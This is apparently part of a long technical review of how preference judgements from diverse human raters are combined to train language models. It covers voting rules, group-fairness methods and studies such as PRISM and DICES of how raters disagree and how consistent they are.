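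Neither analysis covers the case where the raters differ from the users. If the raters in the first example all came from the majority, Nash learning would find the answer the majority likes, and its guarantee would apply only to the majority's welfare.

### Groups that the average leaves behind

A model can also serve one group badly even when average welfare is high. Several methods have other goals, and most require more information about the raters than standard training does.

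| Method | Aim | Whom it favours | What the developer must know about raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min training | Raise the welfare of the worst-off group | The group with the lowest measured welfare, whatever its size | Their groups, and a common scale of welfare |
| Group-weighted loss | Predict each group's choices, with chosen or changing weights | Groups with large weights | Their groups |
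| Groupwise guarantees | Serve each named group nearly as well as the best single policy for that group | Every group that the developer names | Their groups, and those of users |
| Losses based on other voting rules | Follow majority preferences | Majorities | Nothing |
| Reward distributions | Estimate a range of scores or several score functions | Depends on how the developer uses the range | Often several judgements from each |
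| Jury | Follow the vote of a chosen panel | Whoever is on the panel | Which judgements came from whom |
| Personalised models | Follow the current user's preferences | The current user | Which judgements came from whom, and some from the user |

Max-min training looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{k}\, W_k(\pi)$$

where $W_k$ is the average welfare of group $k$. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists one version, MaxMin-RLHF by Chakraborty and colleagues, among the main proposals for people who disagree.

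The worst-off group can be the majority. In the opening example, suppose the 60% get 1 unit from X and nothing from Y, while the 40% get 5 units from Y and nothing from X. Max-min training gives X five times out of six, because both groups then get 0.83 units on average. Always giving Y would raise the overall average to 2 units but leave the 60% with nothing. Max-min training would still give X five times out of six if the first group were 1% of the population.

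Max-min training also requires someone to decide what counts as zero welfare for each group, because the method needs this to identify the worst-off group and preference data cannot supply it. That decision can determine the outcome. For example, adding 5 to all of the first group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but makes the second group the worst off, so max-min training always gives Y.

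Identifying the groups from the data is also difficult, because one comparison per rater cannot distinguish indifferent people from two equal camps with strong views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of people under fairly mild conditions. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can also reveal much more, and recording how long they take to choose may too. This extra information is cheap compared with recruiting new people, but the developer has to record which judgements came from the same person.

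A simpler method keeps the usual loss but multiplies each group's part of it by a weight. Fixed weights can correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters. Suppose a group makes up 40% of the population but only four of 40 raters. Giving those four people 40% of the total weight restores the group's share, but it reduces the effective number of raters from 40 to 20 because the result now depends so heavily on four people.

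The weights can also change during training, so that the group whose choices the reward model predicts worst gets the most weight. This resembles max-min training, but it can favour a group that has nothing to gain. Suppose two groups judge the same two answers, and one splits 90–10 in favour of A while the other splits 50–50. Pooling equal numbers from each gives a 70–30 split and a score gap of 0.85 in favour of A. For the evenly split group, the loss is lowest when the gap is 0, and even then it is 0.69. Any gap in favour of A would raise that loss, so minimising the worst group's loss gives a gap of 0, despite the first group's clear preference. If the second group was evenly split because its members didn't care, this benefits neither group.

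Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by comparing what each group gets with what it could have had. They adapt Nash learning so that, within every group the developer names, no single policy would be much preferred to the trained model. The groups may overlap, so the model chooses an answer for someone who is old, rural and a nurse by combining what it has learned about each of those groups. Every group then gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole.

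The method works best when group membership predicts preferences. If half of the users value only A and the other half only B, no single policy can deliver more than half of the possible welfare, but a model given each user's type can deliver all of it. If the groups are unrelated to preferences, using them doesn't improve the worst case. Small groups get weaker guarantees from the same data, because the error for each group depends on how many of its members made comparisons. Among 10,000 raters, a 2% group supplies about 200. Adding more groups has a much smaller effect, since the required data grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

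Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the welfare that its own best single policy would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning. The improvement is large, and the researchers measured it on ratings they had held back from training. But the test used four fixed options, whereas a language model has to generalise across prompts. The study's other test used six answers to one question, with ratings generated by a language model.

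### Changing the voting rule

A developer who has no information about groups can still change how training counts votes. One option is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. With 100 raters in the 60–40 pool, A > B > C contradicts 80 votes, 40 for B over A and 40 for C over A. Standard training produces B > A > C, which contradicts 100. The Kemeny rule therefore puts A first, as does the Copeland rule.

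In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed losses meant to imitate both rules. The logistic loss keeps rising as the reward model becomes more confident in the wrong order, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. The new losses level off, so once the gap between two scores is large, it matters only whether the order is right.

The Copeland version may in effect use the Kemeny rule instead. An and colleagues prove that it finds the majority's choice for a single pair, but they note that the logistic loss does this too. Once the Copeland version's loss has fully levelled off, summing it over many pairs amounts to counting contradicted votes, which is the Kemeny objective, apart from a small penalty on large gaps. The difference between the two rules matters only when the majority preferences form a cycle at the top, because otherwise both choose the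 answer that beats every other.

Levelling off also has a practical drawback. When the reward model has a pair badly wrong, the logistic loss corrects it most strongly, whereas the new losses barely correct it, so training may get stuck. An and colleagues tested their losses only on synthetic data, so their results don't show whether this would happen with a real reward model. Training on majority verdicts, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, is an easier way to follow majorities.

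Near-copies of an answer can change which answer wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Ten paraphrases of one reply then share the influence a single copy would have had. The developer needs no information about the raters but must decide how to measure similarity. That choice matters because two replies that differ only by the word "not" may have similar wording but opposite meanings.

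Other methods are meant to make lying pointless. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes an approximately strategy-proof method called the Median-of-MLEs, which estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. A rater can't move the median very far by exaggerating. For the same reason, people who really feel strongly have no more effect than people who feel mildly, so the method discards the information that would have made Y win in the opening example.

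### Keeping preferences separate

Every method that ends with one score for each answer has to settle disagreements during training. A developer can instead keep several score functions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes work by Halpern and colleagues that fits a small set of weighted functions that together reproduce the observed shares. For the 60–40 pool, two functions are enough. One ranks the answers A > B > C with a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them B > C > A with a weight of 40%. Together they predict all three comparisons exactly, whereas the best single scale was wrong by about 18 points on each.

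This method works without information about who the raters are, but the developer still has to decide how the model should answer. A model that picks one of the two functions at random each time, and gives the answer that function scores highest, will give A 60% of the time and B 40%. A cautious developer could instead have the model always give B, the compromise that nobody ranks last. The model could also show the user both answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model, which estimates a spread of scores for each answer, leaves the developer with the same decision, because it can show that an answer is contentious but not what to do about it.

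Under a jury system, a chosen panel decides which answer to give. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses reward models as jurors, each fitted to one rater's choices. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices. Language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, and this rule keeps near-copies from splitting the vote. A developer can change the panel without retraining the language model, and anyone with access to the rankings can see how the jurors voted. A jury requires extra computation because the system must write and rank several answers every time.

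Freedman found that the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could both substantially change which answer won. The raters were simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman gave them different weights for moral concerns such as care, authority and purity, and decided, for example, that three-quarters of the 16th-century group would be traditionalists. The test therefore shows that the result depends on who is on the jury, but not how much real juries would disagree.

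Fitting a reward model to every rater is affordable because the models share most of their parts. Each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of a few common score functions:

$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(x,y)$$

Training learns the common functions $v_k$ from everyone's judgements and the weights $w_{nk}$ separately for each person $n$. Freedman reports that Shenfeld and colleagues found ten comparisons enough to estimate a new person's weights. If this holds in ordinary use, a developer could ask each new user for ten comparisons and then tailor the model's answers to that user.

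Personalised models favour the current user, so they avoid many of the conflicts that have to be settled under the other methods. The original rater pool still matters, though. If the common functions capture only differences over length, formality and humour, no set of weights can represent a user who mainly wants more deference to elders. Ten comparisons from that user will only place them somewhere within the range of the first raters' tastes.

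Personalising a model to each user cannot settle every conflict. A model that moderates a forum gives one ruling for everyone in it, and advice on how to treat a neighbour affects the neighbour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also warns that personalised answers could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and notes calls to limit personalisation. Someone would have to choose those limits based on more than the user's own preferences.

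### Who chooses the rule

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide between these methods. According to Freedman, the central point is that pooling feedback from people who differ is already a social choice problem, whether or not the developer sees it as one. Social choice theorists have studied the properties of different rules for decades, so a developer can state which properties matter and look for a rule that has them.

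Freedman's use of instant-runoff voting is a good example, because people with opposite politics could accept the reason for it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds that naming the rule makes its assumptions explicit, so others can compare them.

Arrow's impossibility theorem and later results show that no rule has every desirable property, so the theory narrows the options but the developer must still decide which properties to give up. A rule also covers only the people and groups the developer includes. Suppose that answer A benefits only people in cities and answer B benefits only the young. The table shows average welfare when each combination of age and place makes up a quarter of the population.

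| | Young | Old | City | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Which answer max-min training selects depends on how the developer groups people, even if the people and their preferences stay the same. Grouping by age selects A, because the worst-off age group gets 0.5 under A and nothing under B. Grouping by place selects B, because the worst-off group gets 0.4 under B and nothing under A. Neither grouping shows that old people in the country get nothing from either answer.

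The objection to Conitzer and colleagues' proposal is therefore that the developer who would have chosen the humans chooses the groups and weights instead. A company that wanted a particular result could look for a grouping that produced it, then present that result as the outcome of an impartial rule.

Supporters can reply that standard training makes the same kind of choice less visibly. Pooling everyone's labels weights each group by its share of the labels, which may depend only on who had time to work that month. Publishing the groups and weights at least gives critics something specific to challenge. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose the groups and weights. The method of Brodkey and colleagues reduces the problem by letting a developer name groups by both age and place and protect all four at once, but it guarantees nothing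 to a group that nobody thought to name.

Changing the rule also cannot make up for people who were never asked, because a weight can only scale the judgements that a group has supplied. The rule matters little where raters agree, since every voting rule discussed here puts an answer first if all raters rank it first.

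## Studies of raters: how much people differ and whether ratings are preferences

Changing the rater pool or the voting rule can change a model only if people disagree about the answers they judge. Several teams have asked hundreds or thousands of people to rate chatbots and found a lot of disagreement. Some of it may come from people who have no settled view and would answer differently if asked again.

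### What PRISM recorded

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online work platform Prolific. In November and December 2023, these people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The team matched its British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas to balance the other regions. The participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

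Each participant was asked to have six conversations, with two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so PRISM's participants could use their own standards, unlike InstructGPT's contractors, who had to learn their employer's.

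In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about how important it was for a model to be aligned with their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. The team found that 11% of the links it tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. So when raters write their own prompts, changing who the raters are changes the questions in the training data as well as the judgements.

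Most topics still attracted a mix of people. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when they asked the same thing.

The ranking of the models also depended on who was rating. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. But random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings, especially among the top ten models, so some of these regional shifts could be chance. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. The small open model zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite.

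People's scores depended partly on features that had little to do with values. They scored longer answers higher and refusals much lower. But such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so most of it came from the subject, the content of the answer, the person and chance.

### A few people choosing for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to simulate a small pool of raters choosing one model for a whole population. They drew a pool from the American sample, found the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample and particular groups within it. They repeated this many times, and did the same for Britain.

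Four kinds of pool were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. The other three contained 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. The team measured welfare by the average rating people gave the chosen model and by how often they rated it highest among the models that answered their opening message.

Smaller pools of raters were more likely to choose a model that produced lower average welfare. Pools drawn from one group tended to choose models that were worse for people outside it. In the American sample, 100 men made choices that were worse for the population than those of 100 people drawn from everyone.

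More surprisingly, 100 white people appeared to choose better than a representative 100 for the American population as a whole, but they chose worse for people who were not white. This may be because a pool from the majority group finds the majority's favourite more reliably. Suppose that 75% of a population is white, that white people rate model X 4 points above model Y on average, and that everyone else rates Y 4 points above X. X is then 2 points better on average across the population. If the gap between one person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the two pools choose as follows.

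| Pool of 100 | Expected lead of X over Y | Chance that the pool chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| White people only | 4 points | 98% |
| Representative | 2 points | 84% |

The white pool chooses the model with the higher population average more often because it contains nobody who prefers Y on average. For the same reason, it more often gives the minority the model they like less. White raters in this example do better on the population average only because they make up most of the population, not because they have better judgement.

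No model had more than a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among the four models on the screen. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a single model to satisfy everyone. That is reasonable, but 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance. If the other three models were equally popular and choices followed the Bradley-Terry pattern, a model with a 45% chance among four would beat each of the others 71% of the time in a direct comparison. Participants also asked different questions, so a person may have chosen another model because of one poor answer rather than a lasting difference in taste.

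The team drew each pool of raters from the same sample whose welfare it measured. A pool of 100 therefore included more of the people it was choosing for than a pool of ten did, which probably exaggerates the benefit of a larger pool. Similarly, a representative pool, unlike a white pool, included some of the non-white participants whose welfare counted.

The test also involved no training. Every pool chose from the same 21 finished models, which other people's judgements had already influenced. If men and women agreed on most pairs, training on men's labels might not produce a noticeably different model, even if a pool of men picked a different one from the list. Training could also widen the difference, because it can push a model further towards a group's tastes than any of the 21 had gone. The experiment shows that the choice of people can change which model is selected and whom it suits,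 but it doesn't show how much that choice changes what a model learns.

### Disagreement about what is safe

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answer. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They deliberately chose raters from a mix of age groups and ethnicities. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy in the chatbot's last reply. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the reply counted as unsafe for that rater. In a second set, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, but each person rated only some of them.

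Many of the cases are not obvious. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the second set, gives the example of a person who tells the chatbot that they are fine. The chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One rater might find this reply considerate, while another might worry about its effect on someone who is upset.

About 60% of the individual ratings in the first set were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". In-house safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled each conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

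The raters missed many violations if their job was to apply company policy, which Coyne calls extension. If their ratings were instead evidence of what the public finds unsafe, the experts were much stricter than the public. Majority voting may explain part of the gap. A reply that 40% of people consider unsafe counts as safe under majority rule, although an expert might reasonably want to protect that 40%. The developer could protect them by lowering the share of votes needed to label a reply unsafe, without replacing any raters.

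Which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latino raters scored highest on a standard measure of reliability, but white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. This can happen because standard reliability measures discount agreement expected by chance. Members of a group that calls nearly everything safe will often give the same answer, even if they disagree about which few replies are unsafe. Neither measure shows whether the groups want different things.

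Before the analysis, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. But a person who believes adults should be free to read anything might also mark every conversation safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledged that separating sincere disagreement from mistakes and badly designed questions would need more work.

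### More variety among people than among models

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared how much people differ from one another with how much models do. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The study compared variation on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

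Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three to represent the two ends of a dimension and a balanced position, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A secular or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension, leaving out prompts where the person chose the Llama answer.

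In every country, people's averages clustered around the balanced position, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The team also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' averages were both secular and self-expressive. Fifty-nine percent of people were more traditional than every model, or gave more weight to survival values than every model. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

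This comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models. Each person saw twenty prompts, about 70% of which concerned these two dimensions, so they made only around seven choices on each. Someone who picked at random among the three scored answers would typically average about 0.15 away from 0.5, so people's averages would vary even if everyone chose at random. The models' averages covered many more answers, which removes most of this noise. People also chose from answers designed to include both extremes, while the models wrote as they normally would. Neither point explains why almost all the models were on the same side of the human average.

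The similarity of models' answers also limits what models can learn from raters. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss, and one rater would like an answer that draws on the user's faith. If all the answers are secular, that preference cannot appear in the data, and recruiting more religious raters will not help. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

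They also tested whether the variety of answers affected training. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o choose answers according to one value at a time, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on the choices. The trained models hardly changed with ordinary answers, even when these came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answers on offer but doesn't show how real raters would have chosen.

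### Ratings with no preference behind them

These studies mostly record what someone chose on one occasion. In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on a long history of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political questions at different times gave only weakly related answers to several of them. He concluded that many had no opinion on those questions and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

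People can also form a preference while answering. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and it may depend on the wording. For example, people make different choices when the same treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum by how much information they give about a person's values, from none to a lot. Their examples from PRISM are answers that the same person rated more than once.

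| Kind of rating | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A normal reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 | Remove it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that merely repeated the user's message received 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
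| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a criticism of people who lead insurrections received 63 and 85 | Use it in training |

To detect these problems, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two answers, or ask several questions about the same underlying value. For repeated items scored out of 100, the consistency of rater $a$ is the share of items on which the two ratings are close:

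$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1) - r_a(x,c_2)| \le 15\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x,c_1)$ and $r_a(x,c_2)$ are the rater's scores for item $x$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two scores are within 15 points of each other and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for reworded items.

Consistency checks cannot detect when raters interpret a question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can be consistent while answering a different question. A developer who treats their disagreement as a difference in values may build three personalised models when clearer instructions would have been enough. To find such cases, developers need interviews, or statistical tests of whether groups with similar overall views respond differently to particular items.

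Some variation in a rater's choices is harmless. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the rater has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is true of many constructed preferences. They are concerned about ratings that don't reflect a preference at all, or that change systematically with features a model should not learn, such as the order of the answers.

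### How common inconsistency is

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases, or 20%. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by about 59 points or more on average. In the 44 clearest cases, where the same person gave different scores to exactly the same answer from the same model, the scores differed by 35 points.

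The team classified 25 of those 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They examined only cases that were already inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole. The classification also depended on interpretation. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a stable preference about them.

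Pleasantries are probably overrepresented, since people who write their own prompts are more likely to repeat "Hello" than a question about abortion. The scores may also have depended on the alternatives, because PRISM's participants rated answers side by side. An ordinary greeting could reasonably score 100 next to three bad answers and 50 next to a better one.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues studied seven pairs of similar prompts that 100 people had rated. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and considered one prompt more harmful than the other in the remaining four. Overall, 36% of the paired ratings differed by at least 15 points, but this includes about 106 cases in which people gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score. In their detailed analysis, the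 researchers treat those cases as consistent.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On those, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The share of ratings that differed this much ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor prompts, so wording seems to have mattered more on technical subjects. This may be because raters who didn't know what boron does in a reactor had to guess.

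The researchers' own judgement also affects which ratings are treated as non-attitudes. They expected people to rate a question about self-injury as less harmful if the writer claimed to want to avoid the risks. About 11% of raters clearly disagreed, and the paper interprets such reversals as likely non-attitudes. But a rater who has seen people use safety as a pretext could sincerely think the claim makes the question more harmful.

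### Does filtering remove noise or people?

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. The abstract describes the 13.2 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but the detailed results give it as the gap between the two halves. If the halves were equal in size and rated similar prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

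Even so, changing almost one verdict in five is a large effect for what looks like routine data cleaning. Ghafouri and colleagues see it as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and so isn't ordinary noise, but random noise could produce the same pattern. Someone who moves the slider carelessly will average about 50. If attentive people give a set of dangerous prompts an average of 75, the careless rater will seem 25 points more lenient without having any view about harm, and filtering would remove noise, as intended.

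The scale could also produce the pattern. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 is much less likely to be inconsistent by 15 points than someone who uses the whole scale. A filter would then favour people who find nearly everything harmful over people who make distinctions. Or the less consistent raters could really be more lenient, perhaps because they consider who might be asking and why. In that case the filter would remove an opinion from the data while appearing to improve its quality.

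A developer could begin to separate these explanations by looking at harmless prompts. Careless raters should seem too strict on these, because their scores still average about 50, while lenient raters should remain lenient. Asking raters to explain large changes in their scores would also help and cost much less than recruiting a new pool.

In PluriHarms, raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of their inconsistency. This is fairly good evidence that the filter did not simply exclude one of the groups the researchers measured. It also means that developers cannot avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting different kinds of people. But the flipped verdicts show that the filter changed the balance of opinion, which can happen without a change in the balance of age, sex or politics.

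Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each rater's part of the training loss by a reliability score, which is less drastic than filtering raters out. Weighting has the same weakness as filtering if reliability and leniency are correlated. They did not establish which of the two produces a better reward model. A developer who filters should at least publish how many raters the filter removed and how the results changed.

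### Consistent ratings with a hidden cause

Even an attentive, consistent rater can be influenced by something other than the answers. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied one such influence, people's beliefs about what a system can do, in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Their example is a car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slower road away from it. The quick road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes should prefer the slower one.

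To test this, they showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$) but small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

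These raters compared driving clips, so the study shows only that such beliefs can affect preferences. A similar effect is plausible in ratings of language models, since someone who thinks a chatbot is unreliable may prefer that it recommend a doctor even when its medical answer is correct. The bias could affect a whole pool of raters if the developer told them all the same thing about the model.

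Dandekar and colleagues think raters should know how capable the system will be after training. They tested this in a simulated grid with cliffs, where an agent sometimes moved at random. When half of its moves were random, labels based on the correct error rate led to a higher average return than labels based on a perfect agent (−7.36 against −8.45). But when only 10% were random, the labels based on a perfect agent did better (3.11 against 1.47).

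The study also kept only 146 of its 259 participants after quality checks, which required them to strongly prefer the good driving in two obvious comparisons and to report extreme confidence. The analysis then used only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. These rules remove careless people, but also careful people who rarely report extreme confidence.

Working conditions could have an influence as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose that a share $f$ of judgements comes from people in this state, and that the state raises their chance of choosing a comforting answer by $\delta$. The share of all judgements that favour it then changes from $p_0$ to

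$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of judgements come from stressed people, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53–47 in that answer's favour. Collecting more judgements from people in the same conditions will not remove this shift. The reward model learns it as a gap of about 0.12 between the two answers' scores. Training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

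These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters. They predict that raters will prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records of individual raters, which developers keep private. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label dangerous material, and nobody has shown publicly that the strain carries over into comparisons of chatbot answers.

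If stress does have this effect, removing inconsistent raters would not correct it. A person who is equally stressed in every session could give the same answer each time, and colleagues in the same conditions would agree, so their labels would look unusually reliable.

### How much group difference is left

Random answers usually make groups look more alike. If 70% of one group and 40% of another prefer answer A, but one person in five in each group chooses at random, the data will show 66% and 42%. The true gap of 30 points appears as 24. Such non-attitudes are a reason to think that large studies underestimate differences between groups.

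Noise in small samples can also create false differences. PRISM's regional rankings are vulnerable to this, because results were unstable even with 100 people drawn from the whole pool. Its finding that pools of white people make worse choices for other people is stronger because it comes from many draws, but those draws all reuse one sample of Americans. The five-country survey has far more participants. Noise can explain some of the variation among them, but not why most scored below every model on at least one dimension.

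Differences in how people interpret a question are a more serious problem for claims about groups, because they can produce a large, stable gap between people who want the same thing. If older raters took "safe" to mean polite and younger raters took it to mean unlikely to cause injury, a bigger sample would only measure the misunderstanding more precisely. DICES reduces this risk by asking about specific kinds of harm. The PRISM scores that Kirk and colleagues used to compare models record only how good an answer seemed overall, so a high score could mean that the answer was true, polite or short. After each conversation, participants also rated specific qualities of the answer they had scored highest, such as how well written it was. They then rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. Researchers could use these ratings to separate some of the possible meanings of a high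 score.

Whether ratings are stable and whether they differ by group are separate matters, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring both by splitting the variation in ratings into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{artefact}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{preference}}$$

Repeated ratings by the same people give an estimate of how much of the variance comes from people changing their scores. The rest is stable disagreement between people, which includes any misreadings they repeat. If the scores for an answer had a variance of 600 across a pool, and repeats showed that 200 of it came from people changing their scores, two-thirds would be stable disagreement. Researchers could then calculate how much of that two-thirds is associated with age, religion or country.

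This requires many people to rate the same item and some of them to rate it again. DICES has many raters for each conversation, and PRISM has a few accidental repeats. Zhang and colleagues have released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Adding planned repeats to a dataset like that would show how many of its disagreements remain when the same people rate the same items again.

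## Training experiments that change the raters or the aggregation

Researchers have to train models to find out whether the disagreements seen in studies of raters change what a model learns. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ only in whose judgements they learned from or in how the developer combined those judgements. Several teams have come close to this, mostly with small open models.

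### Predicting people who supplied no training data

In an early test in 2022, the InstructGPT team divided its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4% for contractors they had been trained on.

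The team also hired a separate set of raters who supplied no training data. They came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original contractors).

This is good evidence that the model had not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals. It is a weak test of whether the contractors represented anyone else, because the new raters were similar to the old ones. The five groups had all passed the same screening test and worked under the same instructions, and even the unscreened raters had signed up with the same two companies. A reward model that predicts other freelancers' choices well could still be poor at predicting the choices of people from different backgrounds.

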